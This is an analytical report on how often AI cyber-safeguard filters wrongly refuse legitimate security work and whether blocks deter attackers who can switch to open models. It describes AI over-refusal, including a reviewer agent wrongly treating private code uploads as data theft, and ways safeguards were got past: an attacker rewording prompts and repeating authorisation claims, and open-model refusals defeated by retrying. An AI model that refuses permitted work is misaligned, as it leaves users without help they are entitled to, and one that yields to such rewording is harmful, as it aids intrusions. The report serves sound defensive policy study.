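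More fundamentally, the study includes no attackers. A model that refuses 12% of defenders' requests is useful if it also refuses 95% of attackers' requests, but if it refuses only 12% of those, it might as well refuse at random. Campbell and colleagues argue that models can't distinguish the two groups from content alone, but they have no data on attackers to test this. If the competition's organisers also recorded what the professional attackers asked AI models, researchers could calculate refusal rates for both groups on the same systems in the same week. The difference between those rates would give a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two groups' requests.

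### Benchmarks for false refusals

Many safety benchmarks count every refusal as a success, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, published in 2024, was an early exception in cybersecurity because it reported a "false refusal rate". But according to Campbell and colleagues, it measured that rate on synthetic tasks in the style of hacking competitions.

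Later benchmarks have mostly been broader. OR-Bench tests for excessive refusals across many subjects. FORTRESS (2025) measures both excessive refusals and successful jailbreaks, which is the right way to compare filters, but it covers national security and public safety as a whole. Campbell and colleagues knew of no earlier dataset of defensive cybersecurity requests from a real event.

### Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions

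The best-known figure for a deployed filter comes from Fable 5's launch, when Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is a share of all sessions on all subjects, and it includes blocks on biology and blocks that were correct, so it is an upper limit on disruption, not a false positive rate.

The 5% ceiling on sessions that trigger the filter is almost no guide to how often security work is refused. In the reference traffic model, 1% of sessions concern security, so a filter that refused all of them and nothing else would trigger in only 1% of sessions. If 10% of Fable 5's sessions concerned security, the filter could refuse half of them and stay within the ceiling.

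People have also misquoted the 5% figure, which refers to sessions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) describes the safeguards as triggering about 5% of the time on a user's queries. With 20 requests per session and independent errors, 5% of sessions would be only about 0.26% of requests. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Varin Khera of the security firm SECStrike.ai called the 5% figure a "false-positive rate".

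The figure is also out of date and precedes both the stricter classifier that Anthropic added in July and the 60% reduction in September. Pogorelec also reports a 55% drop in blocked requests for Fable 5.2, but doesn't limit it to cybersecurity. These reductions are hard to interpret without a starting rate, because a 55% drop could take the refusal rate for security work from 2% to 0.9% or from 60% to 27%.

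### Anthropic's sample of defensive sessions

Anthropic has come closest to measuring how often legitimate security work is refused, in its system card for Fable 5.1. The sample contains only defensive sessions, so other traffic can't dilute the result. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

This comparison still leaves out many legitimate users. The system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and Anthropic intends to block penetration testing and exploit development for ordinary users of Fable. A filter could therefore refuse every licensed tester and still have no false positives by this definition. A language model chose the sessions by their content, so it could not verify who the users were.

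In a separate test of vulnerability finding, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive work than Fable 5 did, and about as little as Opus 5. Anthropic drew the test sessions from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the test omits any vulnerability work the probes missed.

### Tests with the filter on and off

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any large gap between their scores reflects the safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for coding agents (paddo, 2026, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*). The cyber safeguards caused the drop, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

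The filter may have interrupted considerably more than 5.1% of the tasks, because a fallback model can still solve some interrupted tasks. If the unfiltered model would have solved 90% of the interrupted tasks and the fallback model solved 60%, each interruption reduces the number of tasks solved by 0.3 on average, and a loss of 5.1 points means the filter interrupted 17% of all tasks. The reference traffic model assumes a false positive rate of 0.01% outside security, which looks far too low for long programming jobs. The benchmark doesn't measure how the filter treats security work, and its tasks are harder than most people's.

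*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes how one individual measured refusals directly, using 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic exam for language models, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the questions, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
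| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The 36% rate depends on the choice of subjects, and would have been zero without the four in biology, chemistry and medicine. It is also out of date. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August, although the safeguards still stop dual-use work in virology and toxicology.

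None of the 15 cybersecurity questions was refused. With so few questions, the true refusal rate for questions of this kind could still be as high as 18%. The result is also reassuring only about textbook exam questions, which don't contain the logs, exploit code or stolen credentials that defenders routinely handle.

The overall refusal rate was lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a larger test that covers many disciplines. Fable 5 refused 9% of its questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. That figure also combines all subjects, and experts wrote the questions to be hard, so they don't resemble ordinary use.

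### Reports from practitioners

Security specialists who tried Fable 5 report interruptions far more often than in one session out of twenty. O'Connor (2026), in *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, recounts weeks of testing with the threat researcher Thomas Roccia in which anything with a hint of cybersecurity sent them back to Opus 4.8, as did some unrelated questions. Khera's firm found that routine terms such as CVE, the standard label for a publicly known software flaw, often triggered a fallback. In June, *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, on the French site Developpez.com, reported similar complaints about tasks as simple as code analysis.

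None of these accounts gives the number of requests or refusals. They don't contradict Anthropic's 5% figure, which covers all use rather than just security work. Together with the Hugging Face lockout, they make it likely that Fable 5 refused far more than 5% of security sessions in its first weeks. They can't show whether the rate was 20% or 80%, because people who had a bad experience are more likely to write about it.

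Some of the refusals were also deliberate. One of Roccia's examples was a request to review a tool that scans dark web sites. Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5 lists dark web research as low-risk dual use, a category in which the company blocks a large fraction of requests on purpose. Roccia had a legitimate reason to ask, so this was a false refusal, but the classifier may have worked as Anthropic intended.

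### Counting complaints

In April 2026, users filed more than 30 reports on GitHub that Claude Code had rejected harmless work as a policy violation. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes this as a sharp rise since October 2025 and links it to a new classifier for Claude Opus 4.7. The rejected material included cybersecurity coursework, but also structural biology and prompts in Russian. The system did not recognise some users' approved exemptions for security work when they connected through the API.

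A count of complaints has no denominator, so it doesn't give a refusal rate. If one affected user in ten files a report, 30 reports represent 300 people, and if one in a thousand does, they represent 30,000. The count can also rise while the refusal rate stays the same, because the product has more users or one angry post encourages others. Many complaints never reach GitHub. On the forum of Cursor, a coding tool that offers several companies' models, one user titled a thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, and a reply said that many others were having legitimate code rejected.

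OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has attracted similar complaints. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, Vaughan counts at least ten substantial reports between April and July 2026, from users including system administrators, telecoms developers and security staff. One user reported that false flags had also blocked the identity check meant to fix the problem. These reports can't establish a rate, and nobody has verified that the people who filed them were doing what they said.

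Codex also had a failure that OpenAI acknowledged. On 9 July, OpenAI changed the instructions for Guardian, an automatic reviewer of the agent's actions that is separate from the cyber misuse classifier. Guardian then began to treat ordinary uploads of code to a user's own private repository as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later. A false positive rate can evidently change overnight, so any measurement needs a date and a version number. A modest set of everyday tasks would probably have caught this mistake before release, though Vaughan is right that no set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt is better than the last one.

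### Why nobody knows the base rate

To calculate precision, an operator needs to know what share of sessions are malicious, and even a perfect measurement of false refusals would not show that. thezvi writes that the vast majority of requests are not malicious. This is almost certainly right, but it would be true whether one security session in 100 were malicious or one in 10,000. In the reference traffic model, precision is 8% in the first case and 0.09% in the second.

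The base rate of malicious requests is hard to measure because blocked requests seldom show what the user intended, and attackers who evade the filter often evade the monitoring too. The rate also changes, since attackers may leave when a filter becomes stricter and return when a more capable model appears. Finally, the rate depends on how "malicious" is defined. A bug hunter who tests a website without permission but reports the flaw to its owner could count as malicious or legitimate.

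One might hope to work backwards from the number of flags. The share of sessions that a filter flags is b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR, where b is the base rate, and rearranging gives

b = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The reference filter flags 10.085% of security sessions. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of exactly 10%, the formula correctly gives a base rate of 0.1%. If the operator instead assumes a false positive rate of 9.9%, the estimate more than doubles to 0.22%, and at 10.1% it is negative. No company knows its filter's error rates on real traffic to within a tenth of a percentage point, so this method fails when attackers are rare.

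When nearly all users are legitimate, the share of security sessions that a filter flags is almost the same as its false positive rate. In the example, the share is 10.085% and the rate is 10%. A company could therefore publish a good estimate of how often it refuses legitimate security work without knowing who the attackers are. It would only have to count flags among security sessions, which the first stage of its filter already identifies, and add the model's own refusals.

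### An audit of flagged and unflagged sessions

To estimate the base rate, people have to review a random sample of sessions, including some that the filter let through. Reviewing only the flagged sessions can measure the filter's precision, but not how much misuse it missed. Anthropic's verification programme already requires human review of flags by default, so part of this process exists.

Suppose experts label 2,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged security sessions from the reference traffic model, without knowing which were flagged. At ten minutes per session, this would take about 670 hours.

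| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Security sessions | 10,085 | 89,915 |
| Malicious sessions among them | 95 | 5 |
| Sessions in the sample | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious sessions expected in the sample | 19 | 0.1 |

If the experts found 19 malicious sessions among the flagged ones, they could estimate the filter's precision at between about 0.6% and 1.5%. They would probably find none among the unflagged ones, but the full traffic could still contain up to about 135 missed attacks. The base rate would then lie between roughly 0.06% and 0.3%, a wide range but far narrower than anyone can justify now. The detection rate would remain very uncertain, because a filter that caught 95 attackers might have missed none or more than half of all attackers.

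A larger sample would help most if it focused on sessions where misses are likely. In the bell-curve model, about three of the five missed attacks are among the roughly 10,000 sessions that score just below the threshold. Auditors could sample these sessions more heavily, along with those from accounts the company later banned. They could then weight the results to represent all traffic. They should also include some random sessions, or they will find only the kinds of attack they already expect.

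#### Mistakes by the experts

The experts' own false positives are a serious problem at such a low base rate. If they wrongly labelled 1% of legitimate sessions as malicious, they would report about 20 attacks in the unflagged sample. Scaling up to all unflagged sessions would give an estimate of about 900 missed attacks, when the true number is five. Every session that one expert labels as malicious therefore needs an independent second opinion and, where possible, evidence from outside the conversation.

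Auditors need outside evidence because an expert who reads only the text can't distinguish a licensed tester from an intruder any better than a content filter can. They could ask a random sample of refused users what they were working on and offer quick access in return for proof, such as a client's confirmation. They could also wait a few months to see whether a victim or another company reported the account. Some cases will stay unresolved, so the experts need a "cannot tell" label. Auditors could then report two results, one counting all those cases as malicious and the other counting them all as legitimate.

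#### Results for each defender

An audit should report refusals per defender as well as per session, because a per-session average can hide a group of people who can't use the model at all. Useful figures would include the share of defenders who are refused at least once a month and the share who lose more than half of their sessions to refusals, each broken down by malware analysts, incident responders and penetration testers. Customers with zero data retention would need a separate arrangement, since the company has no stored conversations to sample.

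Refusal rates measured from a model's traffic can be too low, because people who give up on the model no longer appear in that traffic. Suppose 1,000 defenders each run ten sessions a month, and the filter refuses every session from 100 of them and none from the others. An audit that month would show a refusal rate of 10%. If those 100 people then left, the next month's audit would show no refusals, although the filter had not changed. Auditors can reduce this bias by contacting people who stopped using the model. They can also run the filter, without blocking anything, on traffic from a less restricted model, much as Anthropic did when it tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on sessions from older versions of Opus.

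## Whether refusals stop attackers or send them elsewhere

Auditors can count the attackers a filter blocks but can't tell how many attacks this prevents, because a blocked attacker can switch to another model. If that model helps just as much, the block has achieved nothing, and the filter still wrongly refuses legitimate users. Many security practitioners think this is what usually happens.

### The charge that filters burden only defenders

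In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the friction that arises when safeguards meant to protect the public obstruct legitimate security work. He argues that attackers avoid this friction without needing to jailbreak anything, because they can pick an open-weight model that rarely refuses, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, or strip the safety training out of another one. In his view, the friction was acceptable while closed models reasoned far better than open ones. Since then, open models have made up most of the difference, and the newest closed models have tighter filters.

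Hugging Face called its lockout "the asymmetry problem" and advised defenders to have a capable local model vetted and ready before an incident. DeGrazia at SANS gives similar advice and thinks attackers are "likely" already using local models to avoid commercial restrictions. Bianco says AI companies banned state-sponsored groups, which then moved to self-hosted models, but he doesn't name the groups.

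These authors know the work well, but they also have commercial interests. Bianco writes for Talos, the threat research arm of Cisco, which sells security products. DeGrazia's article promotes the SANS course she teaches on local models, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

The Hugging Face break-in is also a weak example of the asymmetry. The attacking agents had no filter because OpenAI had switched it off for a test, and some of them ran on a model the public couldn't use. The incident shows how a refusal can hinder a defender, but not where criminals go after a refusal.

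### Substitution and the break-even point

A block is worth only the harm that the attacker can't do with another tool. The filter in the reference traffic model, which blocks 95 malicious sessions, breaks even if a miss is about 116 times as harmful as a false refusal. Let s be the share of blocked attackers who get equal help elsewhere. The break-even point becomes

116 / (1 − s)

If s is 80%, the filter prevents only 19 attacks, and preventing each one must be worth about 580 false refusals to justify the filter. That number falls to about 230 if s is 50% and rises to about 2,300 if s is 95%.

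Substitution also changes how wide the filter should be. Suppose again that a miss does 200 times as much harm as a false refusal. The table covers only security sessions, and its unit of harm is one false refusal.

| Legitimate sessions refused | Harm prevented if no attacker has an alternative | Harm prevented if 80% do |
|---|---|---|
| 9,990 (10%) | 19,000 | 3,800 |
| 999 (1%) | 14,500 | 2,900 |
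| 100 (0.1%) | 8,700 | 1,700 |

If 80% of refused attackers find help elsewhere, the widest setting does more than twice as much harm as it prevents, but the two narrower settings are still worthwhile. The asymmetry argument therefore supports narrowing filters more than removing them.

The 580 figure assumes that attackers who have no alternative would do an average amount of harm. They may be the most dangerous, because attacks that need the best model tend to be ambitious. If these attackers, 20% of the total, would have done half of all the harm, the break-even point is about 230. The break-even point depends on the share of harm that moves elsewhere, so counting attackers could be badly misleading.

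Defenders have alternatives too. If another model saves them a share d of what a false refusal would have cost, the break-even point is

116 × (1 − d) / (1 − s)

When d and s are equal, substitution makes no difference. The critics' case therefore depends on attackers switching more easily than defenders. That is plausible, since a hospital's security team may need approval from several people to download a model, while a criminal needs none. But the case weakens as more defenders follow Hugging Face's advice.

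The count of blocked sessions also leaves out attackers who never try the filtered model because they expect it to refuse. Suppose removing the filter would attract another 300 malicious sessions. At 80% substitution, the break-even point would fall from 580 to about 140. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because people who stay away are the most likely to have a good alternative already.

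### Evidence that attackers have other tools

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that hacking frameworks had become widely available and that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks are programs that direct a language model through an attack, and many were originally written for authorised testing. The NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them.

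The most prominent framework, Artex, can turn any language model into a hacking tool, according to an FBI alert described in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The developer eventually removed the code from GitHub, but copies and a commercial version kept spreading. An AI company can't recall such a tool, and a filter on one model does little to stop attackers if the framework works with twenty others.

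Unlike requests to an open model, requests made through resold access normally still go through the AI company's filter, because the reseller passes them on to the company. Resale therefore helps attackers evade bans and identity checks more than content filters. It also suggests that some attackers still find closed models worth paying for. The NCSC's account gives no split between the two routes, so it can't be used to set a value for s.

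The open models tested rarely refused offensive cyber tasks. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but testers got past this by asking again a few times. The open models were also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

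For some tasks, other models work just as well. When Anthropic investigated the June bypass of Fable 5, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted to show that the bypass had done little harm. The test also covered only the flaws in one report, but it compared models on identical tasks, which is rare in this debate.

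Refusals neither stopped the best-documented individual attacker nor forced him to look for an alternative. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses this man, whose working directory OALABS Research analysed. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies, often with vague, unskilled prompts. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he toned down the wording, repeated his claim to have authorisation, and got his answer.

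Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs locally, but nobody tested this. The case shows that a filter that flags under 1% of an attacker's sessions neither stops him nor drives him away. It shows little about how he would have fared against Fable 5's much stricter filter. He might have switched to Qwen and carried on, or found that Qwen couldn't fill as many gaps in his knowledge.

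### Evidence that the best models offer more

Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised it without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship as recently as July, failed every time. An attacker restricted to that older model would have lost the ability to compromise this network without human help.

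AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so they measure roughly the capability that the safeguards are meant to withhold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results establish a large difference between models, but under these conditions they don't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended real company.

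In July, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on narrow tasks, but on long attacks it matched only one nearly seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a more recent estimate for GLM-5.3, the best open model on an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. If that lag holds, an open model will match GPT-6 Astra around spring 2027.

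An average lag hides large differences between tasks. In July, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 made some progress but never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any program on the target (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best closed models reached step 28.5.

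| Task | Best closed models, safeguards off | Open model | Help that a block removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaws in the June bypass report | Found them | Kimi K2.7 found them too | None |
| Complete The Last Ones | 6 or 7 runs in 10 | Kimi K3: 1 run in 10 | About 85% on a single attempt |
| Gain full code execution in V8 | 20 of 41 flaws | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Nearly all |
| Compromise Zero Energy | Every completed run | No published result | Probably all, for now |

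The 85% figure shrinks if the attacker can keep trying. If each run with Kimi K3 has an independent 10% chance of success, ten runs have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, which is close to the best closed model's success rate on a single run. The simulated network did not penalize attackers for setting off alarms. On a real network, ten noisy attempts are much more likely to alert somebody than one, and the NCSC considers the current frameworks noisy and easy to detect. A more reliable model therefore helps an attacker most when the target has good monitoring.

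Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the same pattern with different tests. Kimi K3 did well on bounded technical tasks and was the first open model to complete a scenario in the company's multi-stage suite, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. It completed nothing in the hardest suite, which involves open-ended research on real software. Irregular concludes that open models are limited less by a lack of knowledge than by being too unreliable to sustain a long operation.

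### Which blocks are worth keeping

Blocking is easiest to justify for work that only the newest closed models can do, such as breaking into a hardened network or developing a full browser exploit. For this work, s is close to zero and a single success can do great harm. Blocking is hardest to justify for routine forensics. Any intruder who can run or rent GLM-5.2 can already use it to summarise an attack log, so refusing that task mainly slows incident responders.

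The first criterion in Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks is capability gain, or how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. A jailbreak that unlocks only what other models provide scores low. By the same standard, a false refusal adds almost no safety if the user can get the same help from another model.

The set of tasks worth blocking changes as open models improve. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reported growing concern among researchers about cheaper models in general. A task worth blocking in December may not be worth blocking by the following summer, and a company that never revisits its categories will gradually refuse more work for less benefit. Each major open release is a good time to test the blocked tasks again.

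Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing systems. He wrote this in June, before Astra widened the gap. Even a temporary gap is useful, though. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Once people have downloaded open weights, the release can't be undone, so defenders can't regain that time.

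However, a six-month delay helps only if defenders use the strongest models during that time, so a filter that also refuses defenders loses part of the benefit. A company that blocks a capability to delay attackers should therefore quickly approve the people who need it for defence.

### A local model as the defender's fallback

Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse them and to keep a fallback for essential tasks. He calls the goal "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation, not its supplier, decides what its AI may do. Tracking refusals is useful even for a team that never installs a local model, because it shows which tasks would fail in an emergency.

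A local model also keeps incident data in-house, and no supplier can change or retire it without notice. But someone has to install, secure and test it before an incident. Bianco himself considers it unrealistic for most security teams to build and run a top-class model. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to switch to a local model during an investigation, but a regional hospital probably doesn't. An outside incident response firm could maintain one model for many such clients.

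DeGrazia does not recommend using local models alone, since commercial ones are usually better. A local model takes the work that the commercial model's filter blocks. It can summarise logs, list indicators and do much deobfuscation with little loss of quality. But it can't replace the newest model when a defender needs to find a flaw that only the newest one would find, so verified access matters far more for that work.

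### What a block gives away

CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* describes "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", in which defenders treat a triggered safeguard as a possible sign of a problem and act on it. If a filter stops a review of one file but not of the others, that file may contain something the filter classifies as dangerous, such as an exploitable flaw. *Frontier AI gap drives CrowdStrike SafeMind security models* (Villamil, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, is developing its own security model with Nvidia, so the company has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of general models.

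The strength of the signal again depends on base rates. Suppose 1% of files contain a serious flaw, and the filter interrupts the review of 50% of those files and 5% of the rest. A block then raises the probability of a flaw from 1% to about 9%. That is far from proof, but a team with 1,000 files to check by hand would be sensible to start with the 55 or so that triggered the filter, because they would contain about half of the flawed ones.

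An attacker with a copy of the code can note which files trigger refusals, then examine those files with an unfiltered model, so the refusals narrow the search. If a filter blocks every request to look for flaws, regardless of what the code contains, its refusals reveal nothing about any particular file. A filter that blocks only when the model is about to describe a serious flaw causes fewer false refusals, but each block reveals more. Reducing false refusals this way therefore weakens security slightly, and the usual error rates don't measure that effect.

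### Measuring the difference task by task

For any task, the harm a filter prevents depends on three quantities: what an attacker could do with the closed model unfiltered, with the same model filtered, and with the best alternative. A rational attacker uses whichever of the last two works better, so

harm prevented = harm with unfiltered model − larger of (harm with filtered model, harm with alternative)

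Suppose attackers would succeed at a task 70% of the time with the unfiltered model, 20% with the filter on, because some requests get through, and 10% with an open model. The filter lowers their success rate by 50 percentage points. If a new open model reaches 40%, attackers have a reason to switch, and the reduction falls to 30 points. Tightening the filter would then add false refusals without lowering attackers' success rate. Even if it cut success with the filtered model from 20% to 5%, attackers could still succeed 40% of the time with the open model. The company could also loosen the filter until success with its own model reached 40% without making attackers any more successful.

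The published tests give figures for unfiltered closed models and open models on a few tasks, but not for filtered closed models, because AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards to measure maximum capability. To get the missing figure, testers would have to repeat the same tasks with the safeguards on and let an attacker reword, split up and retry requests. They should include people of different skill levels, since an expert may do nearly as well with Kimi K3 as with Astra while a beginner may fail completely. Running routine forensic tasks through the same three set-ups would show how much each block hinders defenders who have to switch. The NCSC could add evidence from real attacks by publishing how many intruders used open models and how many used resold access to closed ones, where investigators can tell.
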